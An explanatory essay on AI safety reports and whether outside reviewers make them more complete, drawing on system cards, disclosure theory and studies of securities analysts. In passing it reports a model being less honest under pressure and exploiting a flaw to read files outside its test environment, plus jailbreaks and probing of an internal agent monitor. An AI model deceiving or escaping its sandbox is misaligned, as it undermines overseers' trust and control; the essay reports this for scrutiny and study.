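# Does outside scrutiny make AI safety reports more honest?

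## What AI safety reports contain and who checks them

In an AI safety report, a company describes the risks of an AI model it has built, the tests it ran to measure those risks and the steps it took to limit them. Companies usually publish a system card or model card with a particular model, while a risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date. The company that writes the report also sells the model, and its own staff produce most of the evidence. So outsiders read these reports, score them and sometimes go inside the company to check them.

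### Inside one report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is a good specimen, if a long one. The two names belong to one model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, to vetted users. (Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The 5.1 card has 212 numbered pages:

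| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Summary, contents, introduction | 13 |
| Catastrophic risks: weapons, automated AI research, misalignment | 31 |
| Cyberattack tests and safeguards | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) | 49 |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 |
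| General capabilities | 40 |
| Appendix | 7 |

The chapter on catastrophic risks uses thresholds from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models. A model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few experts whose skills a team would need to develop new ones. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Biologists who worked through attack scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. No single score settles which threshold the model has reached, so Anthropic had to weigh mixed evidence. It decided to treat the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, on the grounds that the model rarely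 produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that take expertise to catch.

The cybersecurity results are easier to interpret. The test used a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine that had known flaws and lacked some of the browser's usual defences. With its safeguards off, the model wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. The previous model, Mythos 5, did so in 221.

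The report then describes the safeguards. For Fable 5.1, a detector that uses little compute checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks like cyber work to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. For automated AI research, it also brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR had ten business days of access to the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. According to two footnotes, METR also used a source of information that it could not disclose, and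 it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. Readers therefore get an outside opinion based largely on what Anthropic supplied, but no outside check on the decision that Anthropic based on that opinion.

Anthropic decided to release Mythos 5.1. Its rulebook sets the automated-research threshold at a model that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The main reason Anthropic gives for thinking Mythos 5.1 falls short is that its own researchers had used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing them. The card quotes no specific examples from that use, and Anthropic redacted many of its measures of research speed from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, so readers with only the public documents have to take this part on trust.

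A company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and OpenAI released it the same day with stronger protections. In such a case, the safety report has to justify the claim that the protections are good enough.

Anthropic published some unflattering findings. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, and the company now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". These disclosures don't show that Anthropic publishes all its unflattering findings.

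### Length and timing

OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a web page without page numbers. It has about 248,000 characters, including appendices that OpenAI added after release, and would fill roughly 134 pages at the density of Anthropic's. The Fable 5.1 card has about 392,000 characters. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the card for an earlier OpenAI model a light read and complained that OpenAI leaves out a lot that Anthropic includes. But length is a crude measure. Forty pages of the Fable 5.1 card report the model's performance at coding, mathematics, office work and similar tasks, and the last three pages are mostly a list of websites that Anthropic blocked during one test.

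Google DeepMind puts full results in separate safety reports and a summary in its model cards, so counting only the pages of the model cards would understate how much it reports.

Anthropic's policy is to publish a system card alongside each model, and OpenAI's Astra card appeared on release day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out even earlier, while Mowshowitz was still waiting for the model's general release. Publication was less consistent in spring 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised governments at a summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published them. Fortune reported that a governance expert called the card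 meager when it did appear, and that Google said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. According to the same article, OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not count the model as a frontier model.

Chinese developers publish much less, at least by one count. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), including nine (1.1%) that had such results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, and some disclosure but no matching result for the other 13.

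Nine in 857 is very low, even allowing for the limits of the count. The companies may have run tests and kept them private, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. The total of 857 is also somewhat questionable, because it averages about 95 models per company and many of those are presumably small or specialised variants, a kind for which Google and OpenAI have also skipped full reports. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be if someone counted American releases the same way.

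### How a report can fail

A report is complete if it includes all the relevant facts the company knows, and less complete the more of them it leaves out. Suppose a company runs twelve tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but a rushed team writes up only the seven that were ready. The report is incomplete, even though nobody meant to make the model look safer.

A report is accurate if its statements are true and its conclusions follow from the tests. Suppose a bug in the scoring script counts crashed runs as refusals, so the company reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests when the real figure was 85%. The report is inaccurate even though the company left nothing out.

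Selective disclosure means publishing true good news while withholding known bad news. Suppose outside hackers attack a model's safeguards in five languages. They fail in four and succeed easily in the fifth, and the company publishes only the results from the first four. Every sentence in the report is true, but readers will wrongly believe that the safeguards held in every language tested.

Safety reports do contain errors. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic added a change log to its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 within two days, correcting mislabelled charts and the setting at which the model did best on one benchmark. These errors are small, and the change-log entries don't record who spotted them. Conclusions about risk are harder to correct. Google DeepMind's safety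 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the company's own estimates of the harm from weapons misuse as highly uncertain for lack of historical data, and outsiders have no true value to compare them with.

Completeness is harder still to check, because outsiders don't know everything the company knows. People also disagree about which facts are relevant. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies reveal too little about the models they use for their own research, sometimes before the public can use them. They want to know, for instance, how long such models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They could therefore find a report badly incomplete even if it fully covered the product on sale.

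### Who does the checking

An outside reviewer is a person or organization outside the company's control that checks a safety report and can publish its findings. The biologists who rated Mythos 5.1 do not meet this definition. They tested the model and Anthropic reported their ratings, but nobody had asked them to check the model's safety report.

Public readers see only the released model and whatever the company has published. They include watchdog groups, academics, journalists such as Fortune's, individual writers, and the organisations behind transparency indices, which score companies against a fixed list of questions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's next card chapter by chapter two days after the model came out. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its mind. Mowshowitz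 disagreed outright with Anthropic on automated research, citing a METR estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. An estimate of 1.9 is close to a doubling, and in the 5.1 card Anthropic had based its own conclusion partly on seeing no sustained doubling. Public readers can do this kind of work well, comparing a conclusion with other published evidence and saying when it doesn't follow.

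Some reviewers with access to a company's unpublished material, staff or models are government bodies. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of their safeguards, and that the government testers found universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. Others are evaluators working by agreement with the company. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Auditors come closest to checking a report, because they compare a company's claims with its internal records. METR did something like this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using internal documents and answers to questions that Anthropic provided.

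Outside reviewers can also get access to text that the public never sees. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic says it blacked out some text that would help people misuse the models or would reveal commercial secrets. It promises to show that text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions are appropriate, though the company still chooses the reviewers.

### What stock markets can add

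Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, too few to show much about how reviewers affect reporting. There are thousands of listed companies, and securities analysts have followed them for decades. An analyst, typically at a bank or brokerage, covers a set of companies, reads their accounts, questions their managers, forecasts their profits and advises investors whether to buy or sell the shares. Like a reviewer of safety reports, an analyst is an outsider who checks what a company says about itself, and whose attention may change what the company reports. The comparison is loose, because analysts mainly try to predict earnings, and they start from accounts that are required by law and already audited.

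Analysts tend to cover large, well-run companies that might report honestly anyway, so comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few would mislead. Economists instead look for a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for some companies and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the companies. For example, when two brokerages merge and both had an analyst on the same company, the merged firm usually keeps only one, so the company loses an analyst through no action of its own.

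The next step is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Here are four invented numbers, the percentage of companies that later had to correct their accounts:

| | Before the mergers | After the mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that lost an analyst | 10 | 16 |
| Similar companies that did not | 8 | 11 |

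Corrections rose by 6 points, from 10 to 16, among the companies that lost an analyst. After the mergers, their rate was 5 points higher than that of the unaffected companies. Neither figure isolates the effect of losing an analyst, because corrections also rose by 3 points among the unaffected companies, and the affected companies started 2 points higher. Difference-in-differences accounts for both by subtracting the unaffected companies' rise from the affected companies' rise: (16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without the mergers, the two groups would have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years.

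### Five views of outside scrutiny

People disagree about what such comparisons should find and whether the findings would apply to AI. One view is that readers assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out, so hiding bad news gains it little. Another is that more reviewers make reporting more honest, because each one raises the chance that somebody will find a withheld result and publish it. Others worry that scrutiny makes companies say less, since every detail they publish gives critics something to attack. Some think access and independence matter more than numbers, so one reviewer who can see the internal records and doesn't need the company's goodwill is better than many public readers. Others think only legal penalties make companies honest, because embarrassment alone doesn't deter them enough.

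## The view that silence already gives companies away

Suppose three AI companies have each tested a model for the same danger. Customers who saw the results would value the three models at 90, 50 and 10. Customers know the three values, but not which company has which. Each company can publish its result or keep quiet. It can't lie, because anyone can check a published result.

If all three keep quiet, customers can only value each model at the average, 50. The company whose model is worth 90 loses 40 by staying silent, so it publishes. Customers now know that a silent company's model is worth either 50 or 10, so they value it at 30. That gives the company with the model worth 50 a reason to publish too. Only the last company is still silent, and customers know its model is worth 10 whether or not it publishes.

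Economists call this unravelling, and it happens with any number of companies and any spread of results. Let *s* be the value that customers put on a silent company. Every company with a result above *s* publishes, so the silent ones all have *s* or less. If customers judge silence correctly, *s* is also the average of the silent companies' results. Results that are all *s* or less can average *s* only if they all equal *s*, so every silent company must have the same result, the worst one possible.

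Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a seller of boxed apples. The seller can't lie about how many apples are in a box but can be vague, for example by promising at least six. A sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and got a better price. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

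Grossman chose the case of a monopolist that buyers have never dealt with before and will never deal with again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. The argument still holds in this case, so it doesn't depend on competition or on a company's reputation. That makes it easier to apply to an industry with only a handful of leading companies.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data. The listener follows a policy of "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very bad, so the salesman does best by reporting everything. The listener could equally be a regulator deciding what to do about a company.

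Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, there is no need for a law that forces sellers to disclose. Such a law could even do harm. A buyer whose purchase turns out badly can sue over some fact that the seller left out, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing enormous amounts, some of it irrelevant, and buyers can no longer pick out the bad sellers. (Anyone who has opened a 212-page system card may have some sympathy with this.)

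Grossman and Milgrom were not writing about critics of AI companies, but their reasoning implies that such critics have little to do. A watchdog would have no reason to look for withheld results, because if it discovered the silent company's 10, it would be telling customers something they had already worked out. It could still usefully catch lies, which the argument does not cover because both economists assume that sellers tell the truth.

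### Where the argument breaks

Grossman warned readers to treat the conclusion about disclosure laws with great caution, because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs 25, in staff time or in secrets handed to rivals. The company with 90 still publishes, since it keeps 65 and would get 50 if everyone stayed silent. The company with 50 would keep only 25, which is less than the 30 it gets by staying silent alongside the company with 10. So the unravelling stops there, and customers can't tell the middling company from the bad one. (This isn't the only stable outcome. If customers already expected the middling company to publish, they would value silence at 10, and it would pay the 25 after all.)

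*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveys the models that followed, including Verrecchia's own from 1983, in which companies publish only news good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it. The survey calls the loss of commercially valuable information arguably the most compelling of these costs. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises two results from these models. Companies withhold more when disclosure costs more, and they withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Many measurements in safety reports are rough, so the second result suggests that companies will withhold more of them. The biologists' rating of Mythos 5.1, for example, is probably easier to leave out than a precise score would be.

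Disclosure costs can't explain everything that companies withhold. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back information such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer, which Verrecchia credits to Dye and to a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon, is that investors may not know whether the manager has the information.

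Suppose that 300 of 600 companies never ran the safety test. Of the 300 that did, 100 have a result of 90, 100 have 50 and 100 have 10. Nobody knows how good the untested models are, so customers would value a model they knew was untested at 50, the average test result. If the companies with 90 and 50 publish, 400 companies stay silent, and their average value is (300 × 50 + 100 × 10) / 400 = 40. A company with 50 gains by publishing, because customers would otherwise value its model at 40. A company with 10 stays silent, and customers value its model at four times what it is worth.

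The more companies skip the test, the better the hiding place:

| Share of companies that never ran the test | Value of a silent company | Gain from silence for a company with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 |
| 90% | 49 | 39 |

Customers in this example value the 400 silent companies correctly on average, but they can't tell which ones never ran the test and which are hiding a result. The companies that never ran it bear the loss, because customers value their models at 40 instead of 50. They would gladly show that they have no result to hide, but that is hard to prove.

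Milgrom acknowledged this gap. The proof assumes that the buyer can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom suggested a version without that assumption but did not pursue it. A company that did run the test can also hide a bad result by staying silent if tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and keeps quiet about low quality, and buyers can't tell whether the silence is due to low quality or an inconclusive test.

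The argument also needs readers to infer bad news from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked both sides about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas under the theory they would have disclosed nearly everything.

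How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers trusted silence too much, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. People choosing a supplier for a large contract may well be more careful than people in a laboratory game. But readers of safety reports presumably get very little feedback, since they seldom learn what a company left out.

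In the example of the three companies, suppose half of customers infer nothing from silence and value a silent company at 50, while the other half correctly value it at 10. If the price settles midway, customers pay the worst company 30 for a model worth 10, so in this case silence does mislead people on average.

Even very sceptical readers have limited time. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found a stable outcome in which the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces. Suppose a company runs twelve comparable tests and its readers can absorb three results. The company reports its best scores, 95, 91 and 88. Readers correctly infer that the other nine are 88 or lower, but they can't tell whether those scores are all in the eighties or whether the company failed a test completely.

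### Which assumptions fail for safety reports

Safety reports contain many statements that customers can't check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because the doctor hasn't said what "best" means. Anthropic's statement that its researchers did not find Mythos 5.1 close to replacing them is a bit like this, since it is based on experience that only they had. The count of browser exploits is much more specific, but the public can't repeat that test because the model they can buy has its safeguards on. Customers have little reason to penalise a company for leaving out a reassuring claim that any company could make and no customer could check.

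A reviewer with access can fix some of this by running the test or comparing the claim with internal records. Grossman proposed a warranty, which needs no reviewer. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if one breaks down, because a breakdown is easy to observe. Warranties seem much less promising for the worst dangers in a safety report, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and it might be hard to show that a particular model had contributed to one.

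Doubt about whether a company ran the tests is a serious problem too, especially for the hundreds of Chinese models without safety disclosures. Assuming the worst about all of them would be unfair to the developers of the harmless ones, but some of the others don't deserve the benefit of the doubt.

A reviewer can help without learning a company's score. In the example with 600 companies, suppose a reviewer establishes that one of the silent companies ran the test, but never sees the result. Companies with 90 or 50 publish, so customers can infer that this one has 10, and its value falls from 40 to 10. Asking a company whether it ran a particular test, and on which version of the model, is therefore useful even if it refuses to give the score. Readers without any access can do some of this by comparing a new system card with the previous one and pointing out a test that has disappeared.

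Grossman also conceded that a house can have so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know what to ask about, so silence on any one of them means little. Outside reviewers can reduce this problem by putting the same list of questions to every company, as the transparency indices do, which makes a missing answer easier to interpret.

Companies sometimes don't publish results even when readers know the results exist. Google, for example, published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, although it had already said that it had tested the model. If readers had assumed the worst, as Grossman and Milgrom expect, Google should have hurried to publish whatever it had. Doubt about whether Google had run any tests can't explain the delay, but one short delay is weak evidence because a report takes time to write.

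The biggest problem for the argument is probably that most customers don't read safety reports, and many wouldn't pay more for a safer model if they did. The values of 90, 50 and 10 were what customers would pay if they knew the results. But a firm that buys a model to write code isn't directly harmed if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. For dangers that fall mainly on other people, the values might be 50, 50 and 49, and then no company would gain much by publishing, however sceptical its readers are.

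Reviewers can help people who care about a danger but don't have time to read about it. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence", and a journalist can do this by reporting that a promised model card is missing. The journalist needs no special access, only a record of what companies have promised. Such reporting won't make buyers care about harm to strangers. For that kind of harm, the readers who matter are more likely to be regulators, employees and voters, and a company has a reason to disclose only if they can do something it wants to avoid.

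Reviewers can do less about the drawbacks of disclosure for companies. If Anthropic shows its redacted text only to chosen outside reviewers, as it has promised, they can check it without Anthropic's rivals learning anything. But disclosure still takes staff time, and critics may still attack whatever the company publishes.

Outside information can even make a company publish less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosure is burdensome, better outside information can leave readers worse off. Roughly, a company with a middling result expects outsiders to correct its readers' low opinion anyway, so it has less reason to take on the burden of publishing the result itself. The effect can reverse when concealment is burdensome instead. A company that expects outsiders to expose a bad result gains less by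 hiding it, and under some conditions each source of information then leads the others to disclose more. The effect of reviewers therefore depends a good deal on whether they make hiding a bad result more burdensome or mainly add to the burden of publishing it.

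## The view that more reviewers make reporting more honest

A reviewer who finds a withheld test result must still decide to publish it, and the company may be able to discourage that. It can refuse an evaluator early access to its next model, stop answering a journalist's questions or offer a critic well-paid work. So the case for more reviewers rests both on their finding more and on the idea that a company can influence two reviewers much more easily than twenty.

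Economists developed this idea to explain how a free press resists governments, and they gave two reasons why a larger group might help. It is more likely to include someone the company can't influence, and even if every member would take a bribe, bribing them all costs more.

### The odds of an independent reviewer

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, imagine a government that threatens to stop returning the calls of any newspaper that prints a damaging story. Some papers have little access to lose, and some have readers or owners who care a lot about such stories. Once one paper prints the story, the others repeat it and everyone finds out, so the government needs every paper to give in. The more papers there are, the more likely one is to refuse.

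Suppose each reviewer of safety reports has a 20% chance of being beyond a company's influence (an invented figure). The chance that the company can influence all *n* of them is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance of having at least one independent reviewer is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Reviewers | Chance that at least one is independent | Points added by the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 36% | 16 |
| 4 | 59% | 10.2 |
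| 5 | 67% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 89% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 0.3 |

Going from five reviewers to four cuts the chance from 67% to 59%, while going from twenty to nineteen cuts it by only 0.3 points. If scrutiny works this way, a company would gain a lot from losing one of a handful of reviewers but almost nothing from losing one of twenty.

The formula assumes that one reviewer's independence is unrelated to another's. If the same foundation funds all twenty reviewers, and the company can pressure that foundation, then twenty reviewers are no safer than one. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly say that extra newspapers add little information if they all reprint the same wire stories.

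They also give two historical cases that fit the theory well. In 1971 the Nixon administration got a court order to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, an internal government history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked them, offered them to the three big television networks, which all refused, and then to the Washington Post, which accepted. In 2004 CBS held back photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because America's top general had asked it to. It broadcast them after learning that the reporter Seymour Hersh was about to publish some of them in the New Yorker. But we know about both cases only because the stories got out, and there may be no record of cases where every outlet gave in.

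### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, assume that every outlet can be bought, and show that the number of outlets still matters.

Suppose five reviewers all know about a company's bad test result. Publishing it is worth 15 in attention and new subscribers, shared equally among the reviewers who publish. Keeping it quiet is worth 100 to the company. If all five published, each would get 3, but a reviewer who published alone would get the full 15. To keep all five quiet, the company would therefore have to pay each of them 15, or 75 in total.

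To keep the secret, the company has to pay all five reviewers, because a single publication would reveal it. If four have taken the money and kept quiet, the fifth can earn the full 15 by being the only one to publish. The same is true of each reviewer, so the company has to pay each of them 15, for a total of 75. With six reviewers the total is 90. With seven it is 105, which is more than silence is worth to the company, so it pays nobody.

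In general, let *N* be the number of reviewers who know the story, *R* its value to a reviewer who publishes it alone, and *V* the value of silence to the company. The company buys silence only if *N* × *R* is no more than *V*. Besley and Prat also allow for how hard it is to pass benefits to an outlet. If the company has to spend 2 to give a reviewer 1, each reviewer costs 30 and buying silence already fails with four reviewers. Rules that make it awkward for companies to reward reviewers can therefore partly substitute for extra reviewers.

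Besley and Prat consider a prime minister who offers exclusive interviews, rather than cash, to outlets that stay quiet. An "exclusive" isn't worth much if every outlet gets it, so this method also works less well as the number of outlets grows. Early access to an AI model may similarly lose some of its value to an evaluator when all its rivals have it. But an evaluator that can't do its work without access will want it no matter how many others have it.

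*N* counts only the reviewers who know about the problem. In one version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigating, and some scandals are harder to uncover than others. Many outlets learn of an easy scandal, so the government doesn't try to suppress it. Only the best outlets learn of a hard one, and there may be few enough of them for the government to buy off. If a bad result is in a company's internal records, fifty readers of the public report and two reviewers with access to those records probably make *N* two.

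Threats are a more serious problem for this argument. A company has to pay everyone who accepts a bribe, but it never has to carry out a threat that works. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out in a footnote that a government could in principle deter any number of outlets by threatening to punish whichever one prints the story. An AI company could warn evaluators that any who embarrass it won't see the next model, and frightening twenty of them this way would be no harder than frightening one. Adding evaluators would then help only by making it more likely that at least one doesn't need the access.

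Adding a second reviewer can even make it cheaper for a company to buy silence. *Corruption via media capture* (2016) compares a government facing one outlet with a government facing two, and allows that an outlet may find it harder to expose corruption when its rival has sided with the government. Suppose a lone reviewer would gain 15 by exposing the company, but only 6 if a second reviewer were vouching for it. The company would then have to pay 15 to silence a lone reviewer, but only 12 to silence two, at 6 each.

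Which model fits depends on the kind of failing. If a reviewer can show that a company ran a test and left out the result, a second, friendly reviewer won't help the company much. But Anthropic's view that its model isn't close to replacing its researchers is a judgement that is hard to prove or disprove, so a second evaluator who endorsed it could well make a critic's objection much less persuasive.

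### What happened when companies lost an analyst

The best evidence that the number of reviewers matters comes from securities analysts. They tend to forecast profits that are too high, partly because companies like optimistic forecasts and can take their investment-banking business elsewhere. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) tested whether competition from other analysts reduces this optimism. It used brokerage mergers as a natural experiment, because they left some companies with one fewer analyst.

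They found 15 suitable mergers between 1984 and 2005, which gave them 1,656 observations on 948 stocks. They used difference-in-differences to compare the year before each merger with the year after, with companies of similar size, valuation, recent share performance and analyst coverage as the control group.

They measure optimism as the forecast of earnings per share minus the actual figure, as a percentage of the previous year's share price. It was about 2.7% for a typical company, so on a $50 share the average forecast was about $1.35 too high. After the mergers, the affected companies had about one fewer analyst each, and average optimism was 0.13 percentage points higher, which adds another six or seven cents on that share.

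That effect is small, about a twentieth of the usual bias, and statistically significant only at the 10% level. But the typical company in the sample had about 21 analysts, so losing one shouldn't have mattered much. When Hong and Kacperczyk split the companies by how many analysts they had before the merger, the effect was much larger at those with few. Optimism rose by 78 basis points at companies with five or fewer analysts, by 17 at those with six to twenty, and by 3, which is indistinguishable from zero, at those with more than twenty.

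This roughly matches the table of invented odds, where the fifth reviewer matters a great deal and the twentieth hardly at all. It also counts against another explanation Hong and Kacperczyk considered, that a few analysts can easily collude to stay optimistic. If so, losing one analyst from a small group should change little, and the effect should be largest at companies with a moderate number of analysts, but it wasn't. The estimate of 78 basis points is imprecise, though, with a standard error of 36, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from under 10 basis points to nearly 150.

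A simple comparison of companies with many and few analysts misses most of this effect. In Hong and Kacperczyk's comparison, having one fewer analyst was associated with at most 2 basis points more optimism, and in some versions with none. They think this is because analysts choose to follow companies they already like, so a company with many analysts tends to have many enthusiasts.

An obvious alternative explanation for the merger result is that the merged brokerage kept its more optimistic analyst and dismissed the less optimistic one. So Hong and Kacperczyk excluded everyone who worked at the merging brokerages and looked only at the other analysts following the same companies. These analysts had lost a competitor, but their own employers had no part in the merger. The analysts' optimism rose by 11 basis points, which is significant at the 5% level.

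Two other checks support the result. The companies' actual earnings didn't change relative to the comparison group, so the gap must have widened because forecasts went up. And where only one of the merging brokerages had followed a company, both the number of analysts and their optimism stayed about the same.

There is also some evidence about why this happens. Optimistic analysts were more likely to move to a larger brokerage, especially if they followed companies that few other analysts covered. Hong and Kacperczyk take this as a sign that companies try harder to influence analysts when there are fewer to win over. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the mergers, because analysts were not randomly assigned to the companies with less coverage.

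Hong and Kacperczyk's example of an analyst whom nobody had won over is Meredith Whitney. In October 2007 Whitney, then little known, published a very negative report on Citibank and its holdings of subprime mortgages. By their account, her report forced out bad news that the other analysts had not reported, and they soon followed. Whitney became famous and later started an advisory business, which fits Besley and Prat's point that the reward for breaking a silence is greatest when everyone else is keeping it. The example gives less support to the idea that more reviewers help, since more than twenty analysts followed the bank and that didn't prevent the silence.

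All of this evidence measures the honesty of the reviewers, not of the companies. Hong and Kacperczyk show that analysts make more optimistic forecasts when they have fewer competitors, but forecasts can't show whether companies also keep less truthful accounts. The equivalent finding for safety reports would be that when one evaluator closes, the remaining evaluators judge AI companies a little more favorably. That would matter because readers rely on those evaluators, but the companies' own reports might be no less complete than before.

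The effect may also differ in size for AI safety reports. A blogger who reads system cards and wants nothing from the companies has no bias of this kind for competition to reduce, whereas an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model is much more like an analyst at a bank.

One reason the effect could be larger for safety reports is that most verdicts on the risk of catastrophe are harder to verify than any growth forecast. Hong and Kacperczyk also looked at forecasts of long-term growth, which are harder to check than forecasts of this year's earnings, which anyone can compare with the result a few months later. The loss of an analyst had about twice the effect on the long-term forecasts, relative to how much such forecasts normally vary. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that competition may matter more where claims are harder to verify.

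### Analysts and credit ratings

Stock analysts also seem to restrain another kind of reviewer, credit rating agencies. Agencies such as Moody's grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the companies they grade pay them. Fong, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Do Security Analysts Discipline Credit Rating Agencies?*, used the same brokerage mergers to see what happens to these grades when a company loses a stock analyst.

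They put ratings on a scale of 24 notches, from AAA down to default. Losing one analyst made a company's rating about 0.42 of a notch more favourable by their main method, and about 0.23 by a second method that compared each company with a closely matched group. By the second method, the effect was larger for companies with fewer analysts, as it was for the forecasts. Ratings became more favourable by 1.12 notches for companies with the fewest analysts, 0.39 for the middle group and 0.08 for companies with more than twenty. Measures of companies' financial health, such as debt and assets, didn't change.

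The more favourable ratings also became less useful for predicting downgrades and defaults. Investors apparently didn't notice, since they paid more for the affected companies' bonds. A trader who bet against those bonds and bought similar ones would have made about 1% over the next year. The effect was larger for companies close to default, where a generous rating does the most harm, and for companies that few bond analysts followed.

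Fong and colleagues favor the explanation that a rating agency can't credibly give a high grade while many stock analysts are publishing sober forecasts for the same company. But they also note that some rating models use earnings forecasts as an input, so more optimistic forecasts may raise ratings automatically, without anyone at the agency trying to please a client. The finding about bond analysts supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. The study also shares its mergers and two of its four authors with the earlier one, so any flaw in the merger method would affect both.

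If the result holds, a group that only reads published system cards could make a better-connected evaluator more careful by publishing a sober assessment that readers can compare with the evaluator's own. This could happen even if the two groups don't compete for the same work.

Fong, Hong and colleagues (2012), in an earlier draft under the same title, note that rating agencies, however, may give more favourable ratings when they compete for business. They cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after Fitch gained ground on its two larger rivals, and a study of insurance ratings that found the opposite. A company that pays for its own rating can choose the agency that rates it most favourably. Similarly, if AI companies chose their own evaluators, adding more evaluators could make the verdicts more lenient.

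### Lazy, timid and partisan reviewers

Another possible explanation for the merger results is that analysts with fewer competitors work less hard. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain why this might happen with newspapers. Readers of a town's only newspaper can't tell whether a thin edition means little happened or the reporters didn't look. If a second paper prints a big story that the first one missed, readers learn which it was. Both papers work harder because they fear looking bad next to a rival.

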